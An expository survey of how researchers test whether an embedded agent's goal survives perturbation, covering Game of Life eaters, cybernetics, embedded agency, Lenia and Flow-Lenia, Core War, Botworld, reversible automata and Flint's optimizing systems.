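# Testing whether an embedded agent's goal survives perturbation: cellular automata and other toy worlds

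## Embedded agents, toy worlds and what it means for a goal to persist

An embedded agent is made of the same stuff as the world around it, with no built-in boundary or ready-made channels for input and output. Animals, people and physical robots are all embedded agents. Some researchers test whether such an agent keeps its goal when something disturbs it, using toy worlds, which are small simulated environments whose laws they know in full and which they can run as often as they like. They find or build an agent in the toy world, change something about the agent or its surroundings (the perturbation), let the simulation continue, and check whether the agent still works towards the same goal. The work comes from artificial life, which studies lifelike behaviour in simulations, from agent foundations, which looks for a mathematical account of what an agent is, and from reinforcement learning,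 which trains programs by reward.

### A glider hits a block

The most familiar toy world is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once by the same local rule, each from its own state and its neighbours' states. Every cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. The whole physics of Life fits in a sentence: a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. There is no randomness and no player. Any configuration of cells counts as a pattern, and three small patterns are enough for a first experiment (O marks a live cell):

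```
block      glider      eater

O O        . O .       O O . .
O O        . . O       O . O .
           O O O       . . O .
                       . . O O
```

The block does not change on its own, because each of its four cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell beside it has more than two. The glider returns to the same five-cell shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. The eater, like the block, stays as it is until something touches it.

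A glider that hits a block is an embedded perturbation, meaning that it comes from something inside the world rather than from the experimenter. The result depends on exactly where the glider hits. *Collisions of a glider with common objects*, a page in LifeWiki, the Life enthusiasts' encyclopedia, lists six distinct collisions, not counting mirror images. One shifts the block by two cells in one direction and one in the other. Two produce debris that grows into a larger, well-known pattern, and the other three leave an empty grid.

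The block only sat there before it was perturbed, so whether it still does the same thing depends on what "sitting there" means. It passes one of the six tests if that means staying in one piece, and none if it means staying in place.

An eater does slightly better. LifeWiki's *Eater 1* credits Bill Gosper with discovering in late 1971 that this seven-cell shape can absorb a glider and recover its own shape four steps after the collision. It can also absorb blinkers, loaves and several other common patterns. But of the 56 entries in the collision list for gliders approaching an eater, only one reads "Glider eaten", and most of the other collisions wreck the eater.

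*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, by Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, compares a block to a bottle cap, a glider to a satellite in orbit, and an eater to a ball in a valley, which rolls back to the bottom from wherever on the slopes it is released. Krakovna and Kumar count only the eater as an optimizing system, Alex Flint's term for a system that moves toward a small set of states from a wide range of starting points despite disturbances. The eater returns to its original state after only one glider approach in 56, but the block doesn't recover when hit.

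### Four things that can happen to a goal

To say any of this precisely one needs a target set, the set of world states that count as the goal being achieved. For the eater a natural choice is "the eater alone on the grid". After a perturbation there are then four possible outcomes:

- *Kept and reached*: the agent still works towards the same target set, and gets there.
- *Kept but out of reach*: the agent still works towards the same target set, but can no longer get there.
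- *Changed*: the agent now works towards something else.
- *Destroyed*: the agent no longer exists as the same kind of thing.

A racing pigeon that flies into a storm on its way back to its loft may wait out the rain and get home late, so it keeps its goal and reaches it. It may break a wing and keep heading for the loft in short hops but never get there, so it keeps its goal but can't reach it. It may join the pigeons in a market square and roost there from then on, which means its goal has changed, or it may die in the storm.

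An owner waiting at the loft sees the same empty perch whether the bird is crippled, has settled elsewhere or has died. The bird's arrival doesn't prove that it kept its goal either, because a stranger who reads the ring on its leg may send it home in a box. To find out what happened to the goal, somebody has to follow the bird or, better, disturb it again and see which way it turns. Survival (the agent still exists), success (it reaches the target) and goal persistence (it still works towards the target) therefore need separate names. A bird with a broken wing that is still trying to get home has survived and kept its goal, but has not succeeded.

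It can be hard to tell whether a small Life pattern has kept its goal after a perturbation. An eater that absorbs a glider at the right spot has clearly kept its goal and reached its target state, and an eater reduced to debris has clearly been destroyed. Other cases are less clear. In two of the 56 entries, the glider lodges against the eater as a small extra lump, called a "boat-bit". Another glider can clear the lump away, so LifeWiki counts the eater as an eater of glider pairs. After the first hit, the eater has survived but the target state has not come about. Finding out whether the eater has kept its goal would require sending in another glider.

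A changed goal is even harder to find. When a glider hits a boat, a small motionless pattern, in certain ways, all that remains is a glider travelling at a right angle to the old course. It seems more natural to say that the glider never had a goal than to say that its goal was to go south-east and has now changed. "Kept but out of reach" and "changed" only make good sense for an agent whose aim can be separated from its means. An eater's can't, because both are the same seven cells.

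### Torpedoes, magnets and beetles

The idea of inferring a system's goal from how it responds to disturbance is older than the Game of Life. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) tried to restore "purpose" as a scientific term. It called behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. By this definition, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful but a clock is not, because there is no final condition towards which the clock's hands move, even though its maker had a purpose.

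Negative feedback sets the torpedo apart, because the margin of error between its position and the goal controls what it does next. The paper contrasts this with a snake striking at a frog, a movement too fast to be corrected once it has begun. If the frog moves in mid-strike, the snake misses, whereas the torpedo turns when the ship moves. Rosenblueth and colleagues also describe how feedback can fail. A machine that chases a moving light may overcorrect each time it overshoots, so that it swings past the light in ever wider arcs. They compare it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum who spills a glass of water because the hand shakes more and more as it nears the mouth. In both cases the goal persists but is not reached. The paper described this fifteen years or more before anyone was likely to test it in a simulation.

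The examples had a military background. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where a plane would be by the time a shell reached it. He places the essay at the foundation of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. The essay admits that its definition of purpose is vague. The phrase "may be interpreted" leaves much to the interpreter, and the essay defends the concept mainly as indispensable to science.

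W. Ross Ashby built a physical version of the idea in the 1940s. His homeostat had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet, and each unit's output pushed on the magnets of the other three. Under some settings of the connections, the magnets settled in the middle and returned there when someone pushed them aside. Under others, they moved away from the centre faster and faster. Whenever a magnet swung out to about 45 degrees, a switch in its unit stepped to a new setting, with values taken from a table of random numbers, and kept stepping until the magnet came back. The four switches had 25 positions each, giving 390,625 combinations. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* suggests treating the values that the machine holds steady as its goal.

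Ashby tested the homeostat by reversing a connection while a single unit was running, so that the force that had pushed the magnet back towards the centre now pushed it outwards. The magnet ran off, the switch stepped once to a new setting, and the magnet returned to the centre. When he reversed the connection again, three new settings failed before a fourth worked. An ordinary automatic pilot with its ailerons connected backwards would keep making the roll worse, whereas the homeostat would make the error worse only until it was large enough to trip the switch. The homeostat's target therefore stayed the same even when its way of reaching it changed. But a setting found under one set of conditions did not necessarily work under others. When Ashby tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, the machine found a setting that was stable with the fibre on, but it became unstable again when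 he removed the fibre.

In the 1970s the philosopher Ernest Nagel described goal-directed behaviour by two marks, persistence and plasticity, which McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, restates briefly. Persistence means returning to a past trajectory after an error. Plasticity means finding the same trajectory from different starting points. (Persistence in Nagel's sense is about the path. Goal persistence is about the target, and the homeostat shows that an agent may keep the target while dropping the old path entirely.)

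A dung beetle has both marks. It rolls its ball away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it, and keeps its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand, wherever on the pile it began. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, use the beetle to argue that the guidance comes from outside the animal, in this case from polarized light in the sky. When researchers put small shields on beetles' heads to block their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Their legs still worked, and presumably they still had the urge to leave. An experimenter can therefore make an agent fail without changing its goal, by disturbing whatever it steers by.

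But a rock falling down a well also has both marks, to a small degree. Drop it from anywhere over the shaft, or knock it against the wall on the way, and it still ends up at the bottom. Babcock and McShea call the rock minimally goal-directed. They deny that it is an agent, because nothing inside the rock controls any part of it, while even a bacterium controls its own flagellum. If they are right, a system can pass every test of returning and converging and still not be an agent. The eater, which is like a ball in a valley, would then probably be more like the rock than the beetle.

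### Alexei and Emmy

All these writers start with an object already separated from its surroundings. Rosenblueth and colleagues do so explicitly, defining input as any outside event that modifies the object and output as any change the object produces outside itself. For a torpedo, the boundary between object and surroundings is clear. Within agent foundations, Demski and Garrabrant ask in *Embedded Agency* (2019) what happens to the theory of rational action when no boundary is given in advance.

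Demski and Garrabrant explain the problem with two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. For Alexei the world is a function $f$ from actions to results, and choosing well means finding the action $a$ that makes $f(a)$ largest. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like him dualistic. Their standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers.

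Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, which causes her four problems. She has no well-defined input and output channels, so there is no function she can feed actions into. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She can reason about herself and improve herself, but she must ensure that the improvements preserve her original goals. Her parts are of the same kind as the rest of the world, so they can break, change, or start to work against her.

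The first trouble arises with a standard way to judge an action $A$, which is to ask how probable a good result $B$ is given that one does $A$. This probability is $P(B \mid A) = P(B \wedge A)/P(A)$. But an agent that knows itself well may already know that it won't do $A$. Then $P(A)$ is zero, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the agent has no way to work out what would have happened if it had done $A$. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as an open problem, along with much else about Emmy. Their worries about self-improvement and unruly parts are specifically about goal persistence, because the perturbation comes from within the agent, either from its own learning or from a part that has begun to pursue something else.

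An eater shares three of Emmy's four problems. It has no input or output channels, it is tiny compared with its grid, and it is made of ordinary cells that a passing glider can flip. It does not reason about itself, so it cannot show what self-improvement does to a goal. Life can in principle carry out any computation, so someone could build a pattern that does reason about itself, but it would be far larger than the eater's seven cells.

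### What a world without boundaries forces one to decide

In reinforcement learning, a fixed protocol gives the agent an observation and a reward and receives an action in return, so the experimenter knows from the start what the agent is, what it can sense and do, and, at least nominally, what its goal is. Events in the simulated world cannot rewrite the program that chooses the actions. This works very well for training, but it rules out damage to that program from within the world, which is the kind of damage that matters when testing whether an agent's goal survives.

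Life has no such protocol. The experimenter has to decide which cells are the agent, and the choice can change the result. According to LifeWiki's *Block*, a collision between a glider and a block would normally destroy both, but with a suitable motionless pattern alongside, the remains can grow back into a block. A larger pattern known as eater 2 works in this way. An experimenter who counts only the block's four cells as the agent will credit them with a robustness that they lack without the neighbouring pattern. The experimenter also has to decide what the goal is, without a reward signal to go by, and how much a pattern can change and still count as the same agent. The artificial-life researcher Randall Beer has asked that last question about the glider.

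In return, a toy world lets the experimenter find out what an agent would have done in other surroundings, which Emmy cannot do from inside her world. A deterministic world runs only one way from a given start, so a single run can't answer the question. But the experimenter can move the agent's pattern into a different context (the surroundings into which an agent pattern goes) and run the grid again. The experimenter sees the whole world from outside, as Alexei sees his game, while studying an agent that is embedded in its world, as Emmy is. Krakovna and Kumar chose Life for similar reasons. It is deterministic and has no built-in boundary between agent and environment, and they judge it rich enough for goal-directed behaviour to emerge yet simple enough for explicit definitions.

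## Choosing the world

Researchers can choose from several toy worlds, including the Game of Life. A study of goal persistence needs a world that meets five requirements. The agent should be embedded, so that events in the world can damage it. Researchers need some way to find or build agents. They must also be able to change one thing while leaving everything else alone, tell afterwards how the agent fared, and repeat the run thousands of times with little compute. No existing world does well on all five.

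### Life, where most things break

Because Life is deterministic, if an experimenter flips a single cell and runs the grid again, any difference in the outcome comes from that flip.

Agents worth testing are hard to find in Life. The post *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* says that people who play with Life notice that objects often disappear and that most collisions destroy both objects. Anyone who wants an agent with a richer goal than an eater's would have to build it. Another post, *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, says Life is too verbose for writing even the test situations by hand.

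### Lenia and Flow-Lenia

Lenia, which Bert Wang-Chak Chan introduced in 2019, replaces Life's live and dead cells with numbers between 0 and 1. All the cells update together by the formula

$$A^{t+\Delta t} = \left[\,A^t + \Delta t \cdot G(K * A^t)\,\right]_0^1$$

Here $A^t$ is the grid at time $t$. The term $K * A^t$ is a convolution: for each cell it gives a weighted average of the surrounding cells, with weights from a fixed pattern $K$, the kernel. For Orbium, Lenia's standard glider, the kernel is a ring, so cells about half a kernel radius away count most. The growth function $G$ turns the average $x$ into a number between −1 and 1:

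$$G(x) = 2\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

The rule multiplies this growth by the step size $\Delta t$ and adds the result to the cell's old value. The square brackets stand for clipping, which then sets anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0.

Orbium's rule has $\mu = 0.15$ and $\sigma = 0.015$. With a step size of 0.1, a cell at 0.5 whose neighbourhood average is 0.15 has a growth of 1 and rises to 0.6. At an average of 0.165, the growth is about 0.21 and the cell rises to 0.521. At 0.18, the growth is −0.73 and the cell sinks to 0.427. A cell therefore grows only when its neighbourhood is neither too empty nor too full, much as in Life. In empty space the growth is −1, but clipping holds the cells at 0.

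Lenia supports a much wider variety of moving patterns than Life, and its users call them creatures. They are hard to find, because most rules produce none. Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Lenia*, dealt with this by changing the update so that the total of all cell values never changes. They treat the values as amounts of matter. The quantity $U$, which was the growth in Lenia, becomes a map of where matter tends to go, and matter moves with the velocity

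$$F = (1-\alpha)\,\nabla U - \alpha\,\nabla A$$

The first term moves matter toward higher values on the map $U$. The second moves it away from crowded places, and the weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 as a cell approaches a critical mass. Each cell's matter moves along $F$ and spreads over a small square. Every cell under that square receives its share, so the total amount of matter stays constant.

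Plantec and colleagues ran the same 105 random rules in Lenia and Flow-Lenia, starting from a patch of random values. After 150 steps, most of the Lenia grids were empty or overrun, while most of the Flow-Lenia grids held compact patterns. They then used an evolutionary search to look for creatures that travel fast in one direction. The search found them in Flow-Lenia, but in Lenia it found only patterns that explode across the grid. Further searches in Flow-Lenia found creatures that turn, push through obstacles, or climb a chemical gradient to its source. One step on a 128-by-128 grid took about 255 microseconds on a graphics card, so 10,000 steps take under three seconds.

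The gradient climber suits a persistence test well because its target set is easy to state: the creature is at the source. But Flow-Lenia conserves mass, so a creature's matter remains after a collision, whereas a Lenia creature can vanish. Plantec and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their creatures inherently more robust and comparisons with Lenia difficult. Remaining matter is therefore hardly evidence that a creature has survived, let alone that it has a goal. The experimenter has to check whether the matter still has the creature's form and whether it still climbs the gradient.

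### Core War

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, the agents are short programs called warriors, which players write in a simple assembly language. The world is a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The simulator places the warriors at random in the memory and executes one instruction from each in turn. It makes no distinction between code and data, so a warrior can read or overwrite any cell, including its own code and its opponent's. A process that executes the instruction DAT dies, and many warriors attack by scattering DATs through the memory. A DAT that lands in a warrior's code is an embedded perturbation, like a glider that hits a block.

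The simulator keeps track of which instruction each warrior runs next. This record is part of the warrior but lies outside the memory, so no opponent can overwrite it.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors. They gave the model a warrior's code and asked for an improved version, and an evolutionary search kept the best variants. To preserve variety, the search compared each variant only with others that started a similar number of processes and used a similar amount of memory.

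A battle of $N$ warriors lasts up to 80,000 steps, with $N$ points spread evenly over its length. The warriors still alive at each step split that step's points. In a duel, each warrior gets one point if both survive to the end, while a warrior that kills its opponent halfway through gets one and a half. The warrior with more points wins. Each result is averaged over 20 random placements.

In their first experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of these opponents. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% on average, so most were specialized against one opponent. The second experiment used 96 longer runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. In every round, the search had to produce a warrior that could defeat all the previous ones in its run. The researchers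 then tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors that the winners had not trained against. The average share they beat or tied rose from round to round, and one evolved warrior beat or tied 84.5%. The winners' results also grew slightly more alike across the 96 runs, although their code did not. This convergence showed up only in the statistics over many runs.

If each opponent counts as a context, this measures robustness over a large, stated range, but it does not measure goal persistence. Suppose a DAT wipes out the part of a warrior that attacks and leaves a small loop that does nothing but run. The loop may last to the end of the battle and earn a tie, the same score as a warrior that fought throughout. Telling the two apart would require looking at what the damaged code did next.

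### Botworld and gridworlds

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein designed Botworld, a cellular automaton released by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for studying agents that modify themselves. Its squares hold robots and items, and each robot carries a small computer whose program is stored in one of the robot's own memory registers. The program is part of the world, since a robot can overwrite that register and can also inspect, destroy and build other robots. But each robot receives a report of what happened on its square and leaves its next command in an output register, so it has the clearly defined input and output that an embedded agent is supposed to lack. The rules also treat a robot as a single object, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide where the agent ends.

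*Exploring Botworld* describes several small games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which two robots each hold an item worth one dollar to their own player and two dollars to the other player. They have one step to decide whether to carry the item to the other player's home square. The post presents Botworld as a tool for explaining how theories of AI apply to odd situations, such as an agent whose source code others can read, and says there are no plans to make it more than that. Someone studying self-modification could still use it to compare a robot's program before and after it rewrites itself, but they would have to write the robots by hand.

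A gridworld is a small map of squares on which a program learns to move about for reward. Training produces the agents, and their reward serves as a score. The experimenter can move walls, hide the goal or change the map, and later sections report how learning agents respond. But as is usual in reinforcement learning, the agent's program sits outside the map, where changes to the map can't damage it.

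| World | Is the agent part of the world? | Source of agents | Possible perturbations | Scoring | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Entirely | Known patterns, hand-building | Flipped cells, gliders | Exact comparison of cells, but the experimenter must choose the goal | Very low |
| Lenia | Entirely | Difficult search | Changed cells, obstacles | Total cell value, shape, movement | Low, rising with resolution |
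| Flow-Lenia | Entirely | Easier search | Walls, gradients, other creatures | Shape and movement, since matter always survives | About 0.26 ms a step |
| Core War | Its code, but not the record of its next instruction | Human archives, evolution | Opponents, overwritten instructions | Built in, but only for survival and dominance | Up to 80,000 steps a battle |
| Botworld | Yes, with built-in input and output | Hand-written programs | Other robots, rewritten registers | Value of items brought home | Low for small games |
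| Gridworld | Only its body | Training | Changes to the map | Reward | Low once trained |

Flow-Lenia looks like the best choice for testing a moving creature with a destination, and Core War for testing damage to a program. Life is still the best choice for exact results about small patterns.

### A plan for a purpose-built world

*Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* describes what a world designed for this kind of work would need. The post is a plan and reports no results. The world should be able to express the standard puzzles of decision theory, including the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent chooses between five dollars and ten while reasoning about its own choice. The agent must be able to discover the facts it needs, since the same code has to work in many puzzles. Designers must be able to swap one agent for another and compare their scores. Some puzzles need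 a reliable predictor of the agent's behaviour. Ideally this predictor would also be built inside the world, but the post offers no idea of how to do this safely. The world should also run fast enough to search for agents automatically.

The proposed design is close to Core War. Memory is a circular tape, and each slot records a value, whether the slot holds money, and whether an agent is currently executing there. Agents can test a slot for money or for an executing agent. Core War, by contrast, keeps the record of where programs are executing outside memory. An agent's score is the number of dollars it collects.

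A reader of the post objected that "collecting" presupposes a boundary around the agent, which the project was meant to avoid, and suggested rewarding agents for changing the world in some particular way. The author agreed that something was fishy and proposed that agents paint money their own colour. This is better for a persistence study because "most of the money is red" describes a set of world states, and anyone can check it without deciding where the agent ends.

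The post also contains a pre-mortem, a list of ways the project might fail. One worry is that specifying an insertion point, where the agent starts, lets the experimenter skip the hard problem of finding the agent's boundary. The post responds that something in the world could copy and run the agent's code before the agent itself starts, so that the agent has to work out what has happened to it. This makes the agent's task harder, but the experimenter still has to say what the agent is. In a persistence study, a known starting point is mostly useful because it gives a definite "before". But once a warrior has copied itself to three places or a creature has split in two, the insertion point no longer determines which of them is the agent.

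Another worry is that the designer is outside the world and doesn't suffer its consequences. The author answers that the designer can't interfere once the run begins, so everything the designer knows has to be in the program. This seems right, and being outside the world also makes controlled reruns possible. The danger is that a designer tunes an agent to the same puzzles that will test it. The post suggests keeping some environments private until the scoring, and the gap between 96.3% and 27.9% in Core War shows how much weakness such tuning can hide.

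The author thinks the most likely failure is that only automatic search finds successful agents and nobody understands them, but says people could still experiment on them, as they do with humans. A perturbation test is one such experiment, so it doesn't require anyone to read the code. But someone must first state the agent's target set, and a wrong guess can make a goal that persisted look like one that changed. Kumar and colleagues found that a simple statistical model, given only a warrior's source code, could explain about 46% of the variation in success among warriors it had not seen. This helps somewhat in picking good fighters, but it doesn't show what a warrior is trying to do. The language model's comments in the code can't be relied on for this either, because Kumar and colleagues warn that they may be wrong.

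### Reversible worlds

In Life, many different grids lead to the same next grid, so nobody can work out the past from the present. In a reversible automaton, every state has exactly one predecessor. *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* argues for such automata mainly because the laws of physics appear to be reversible, at least to an extremely good approximation, so lessons about agents might carry over better to the real world. It names three candidates (Critters, the billiard ball computer and the Single Rotation Rule) but describes no experiments with agents in them.

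Reversibility makes some things easy to prove. On a finite board, every run eventually returns to its starting state, because there are finitely many states and none has two predecessors. So when two gliders collide, some live cells must eventually leave the area of the collision. If they all stayed, a finite board around that area would never return to its state before the gliders met. Some reversible rules also keep the number of live cells constant, so objects may change shape but can't all disappear.

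Reversibility rules out the eater. After an eater absorbs a glider, the grid is the same as if the glider had never come, and a reversible rule forbids two different pasts from leading to the same present. More generally, suppose the target set consists of states of a whole finite board, and a board in the set always stays in it. Each state in the set then has its only predecessor in the set too, so no run can enter from outside, and the basin of attraction is just the target set itself. In the discussion below the post, its author makes the related point that long-term optimization is impossible in a finite reversible world, because a run visits all the states it can reach equally often. A reader replied that an optimizer might still influence which states are reachable by choosing the starting state.

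An agent in a reversible world can repair itself if it sends the record of the damage somewhere else, as a refrigerator keeps its inside cold by warming the kitchen. The target set must then constrain only the agent's own region. This is closer to how real organisms recover, and experimenters could measure how much disorder an agent must get rid of to keep its goal. A serious drawback for a first study is that reversible worlds have far fewer catalogued patterns than Life, which has fifty years' worth.

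### When the step size decides the result

Lenia's formula includes a step size, $\Delta t$, which Life does not need. The formula resembles Euler's method, the simplest way to simulate continuous change, which repeatedly calculates the current rate of change and moves a short step at that rate. Shorter steps normally give a more accurate result. But Davis and Bongard (2022), in *Step Size is a Consequential Parameter in Continuous Cellular Automata*, found a small Lenia glider that is stable at step sizes between about 0.245 and 0.978 and vanishes at both shorter and longer ones. Orbium behaves as expected. According to *Intention to explore the role of discretization in the emergence of self-organization* (2022), it lasted 512 steps at step sizes of 0.033 and 0.1 but became unstable at 0.3.

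Step size can also change what a pattern does while it survives. Davis and Bongard started a frog-like glider from identical conditions in an extension of Lenia. It hopped at a step size of 0.1, meandered at 0.025 and moved in a corkscrew at 0.0125. These differences arose without any perturbation, but an experimenter who saw such a change after a perturbation might well report a changed goal.

Davis (2024), in *Discretization-Dependent Dissolution of Gliders in (Dis)Continuous Systems*, tested 19 gliders from Lenia, related automata and a simulated chemical reaction. He varied the step size, the spatial resolution and, for many of them, the numerical precision. Eight gliders fell apart at some fine setting but held together at a coarser one. The three from the chemical reaction seemed to do the same, though Davis calls that result tentative. The other eight never gained stability from a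 coarser simulation. At one setting, the small glider from the earlier study survived 1,024 steps with 16-bit numbers but not with the more precise 32-bit or 64-bit ones. Davis found no easy way to predict which gliders would need coarse settings, and two gliders that followed the same rule or looked alike could differ in this respect.

For most of these gliders, Davis counted a pattern as persisting as long as its total cell value stayed within about 30% of the starting value. A glider that turned round would still count as persisting, so the settings may affect behaviour more than his counts show.

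Other researchers had suspected that clipping was the cause. Davis (2024), in *Non-Platonic Autopoiesis of a Cellular Automaton Glider in Asymptotic Lenia*, used a version of Lenia that needs no clipping and found a glider that lasts 100 steps at a step size of 0.2 but disappears sooner at both 0.17 and 0.26. When he mapped the settings at which it survived, the edge of the region looked fractal, with more detail appearing at every magnification. A test of whether a glider survives changes in settings therefore needs to try more than one neighbouring setting.

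A study in Lenia should begin by running the undisturbed agent at a range of step sizes, resolutions and number formats. The runs should cover the same simulated time, so half the step size means twice as many steps. The experimenter can then repeat the perturbation at every setting where the undisturbed agent survives and behaves as before, and report how often the verdict is the same. This check matters because an agent near the edge of its stable range may die from a push that would be harmless at a slightly different step size. A glider that needs coarse steps is still worth studying, since a toy world is whatever its program computes, but the step size is then part of that world's physics, and a result at 0.3 may not hold at 0.2. Flow-Lenia needs the same check, because Plantec and colleagues kept the step size at 0.2 throughout their random search. Life and Core War don't need it, because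 they have no adjustable step size and no rounding.

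## Marking off the agent and stating its goal

The rules of Life and Lenia don't specify an agent or a goal, so the experimenter has to mark off the agent and state its goal.

### Cutting a hole for the agent

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* marks off the agent with an operation called instantiation, which places an agent pattern $p$ into a context $c$. A third pattern, the mask $m$, shows which cells the agent fills. Each cell $(i,j)$ of the new board is

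$$c_m(p)(i,j) = \begin{cases} p(i,j) & \text{if } m(i,j) \text{ is true} \\ c(i,j) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The experimenter cuts a hole in the context and places the agent in it. By default, the hole covers the agent's live cells and every cell that touches one. For a block, this is a four-by-four square with the four live cells in the middle. For an eater, it is an irregular patch of 28 cells, seven of them live. The dead cells around the edge ensure that no live cell of the context touches the agent at the start.

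Krakovna and Kumar think the operation might apply to any deterministic world with discrete steps. Core War already does something similar when its simulator writes a warrior into memory.

The mask applies only at the first instant. Krakovna and Kumar confirmed this when a reader asked whether it follows a moving glider. Finding the agent again later would take some kind of reverse operation, which they had not worked out. This is a problem for a persistence test, which has to find the agent after the perturbation. With an eater, the experimenter can check the same 28 cells at the end of the run. But a glider leaves its original 22 cells within twenty steps, and a damaged agent may no longer have the expected shape.

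### Following an agent through time

In *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, Biehl explains why Life can't be split once and for all into two connected machines, a glider and its environment, each taking the other's output as its input. A glider can appear and disappear during a run, so the split would have to appear and disappear with it. Even while the glider exists, no function can determine its state from the board. Biehl's example is a board with two gliders, where the one at the bottom right is exactly what the one at the top left will turn into seventeen steps later. Either arrangement, taken alone, is a state of the same glider, so the board has two equally good answers, but a function from boards to glider states can return only one.

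Someone who had watched the run from the beginning would know which glider was which, which suggests defining an agent by its whole history rather than by a snapshot. *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, an artificial life paper by Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, takes this approach. Its basic object is a spatiotemporal pattern, a choice of cells at several time steps together with their values. Biehl and colleagues let the cells differ from step to step because a bacterium constantly replaces its particles and many organisms move. They also want to recognise the same agent in histories that started differently, where it may occupy other cells or make other choices.

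Most spatiotemporal patterns are arbitrary collections of cells, so they need a way to pick out the ones that hang together. They cut a pattern $x_O$ into parts $x_b$, write $\pi$ for that way of cutting it, and calculate

$$\mathrm{mi}_\pi(x_O) = \log \frac{p(x_O)}{\prod_{b \in \pi} p(x_b)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a pattern turns up when the world starts from a random state. Suppose a pattern has two parts, each of which turns up in one run out of ten. If the parts were independent, they would turn up together in one run out of a hundred. If they actually turn up together in one run out of twenty, the fraction is 5 and its logarithm is positive. Biehl and colleagues call a pattern integrated if the logarithm is positive for every way of dividing the pattern into parts. They expect living things to score well because half a bacterium is much rarer than a whole one. The same isn't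 true of rocks, since half a rock is also a rock.

They tested a simplified version on a four-by-four Life board whose edges wrap around. Every starting board was equally likely, and they looked at steps 8 to 10, treating each cell at each step as a separate part. Three steps of an empty board scored 4.9, while the best patterns scored 81.9 and 85.4. They then took a run with a moving pattern and selected 14 of the 16 cells at each step. The best selection scored 54.4 and the worst 32.5. When they shifted the starting board down by one cell, the best selection scored only 39.8, but shifting the selection down by one cell too brought the score back to 54.4.

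The second 54.4 was guaranteed, since position makes no difference on a board that wraps around. The fall to 39.8 is more informative, because it shows that the score drops when the selected cells don't move with the pattern. But Biehl and colleagues call their results inconclusive on whether the method finds structures that matter for agents. Their board was too small to recover the familiar Life patterns they had hoped to find. Larger boards quickly become unmanageable, because the number of possible states rises from 65,536 on a four-by-four board to about 18 billion billion on an eight-by-eight board.

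Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, extends the measure by taking its lowest value over all ways of cutting the pattern into parts. A high value means that every part makes the other parts more probable. He points out that soap bubbles have this property too, so it can pick out things that persist but not agents specifically. He also defines action and perception, but leaves the pursuit of goals undefined. Researchers have also measured the boundaries of Lenia creatures, as the account of the Lenia experiments explains. For small Life patterns, an experimenter can simply search the final board for the agent's known shape in every position and phase.

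### Flint's optimizing systems

To state the goal, work in agent foundations usually starts from *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020). It defines an optimizing system as one that moves into a target set of states from any state in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps moving towards the same target set when something perturbs it on the way. The system includes everything involved, which for a house under construction means the builders, the materials and the blueprint. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it up again the next day.

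A simpler example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts from an estimate $x$ and repeatedly moves $x$ a little way down the slope of $(x^2-2)^2$. If someone overwrites $x$ while the program is running, the program can still end at 1.414. With the step size in the published code, estimates of 1 and 10 lead to 1.414, but −1 leads to −1.414, and 30 makes the estimate swing further and further from zero. The basin is therefore smaller than Flint claims, since he includes every number the computer can store. Whether the program keeps its goal after someone overwrites $x$ with −1 depends on how one states the goal. It fails if the target is 1.414 but succeeds if the target is any number whose square is 2.

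Flint proposes three measures:

- *Robustness*: in how many ways, and how hard, one can perturb the system before it stops moving towards its target set. A self-driving car copes if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone scrambles critical memory in its computer.
- *Duality*: how clearly the system divides into a part that does the optimizing and a part that it works on. A robot that moves a vase divides easily, and a growing tree doesn't divide at all.
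- *Retargetability*: whether a microscopic change can turn the system towards a different target set. A few changed memory cells can send the robot's vase to another table, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different place in its valley.

Suppose a robot has the job of getting a ball to the bottom of a valley. The robot can get the ball past obstacles that would have stopped it alone, such as a fence, but it also gives the system new ways to fail. One flipped bit may disable the robot. A different small change might reverse a sign in its code, so that it carries the ball to the highest point with the same skill. Flint distinguishes the first kind of damage, which destroys the agent, from the second, which changes its goal. But Flint also says that a system dies when something pushes it beyond the rim of its basin. This would apply equally to a healthy robot that keeps trying to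 climb a fence that is too high for it. A persistence test has to treat that robot differently, because its goal is intact but out of reach.

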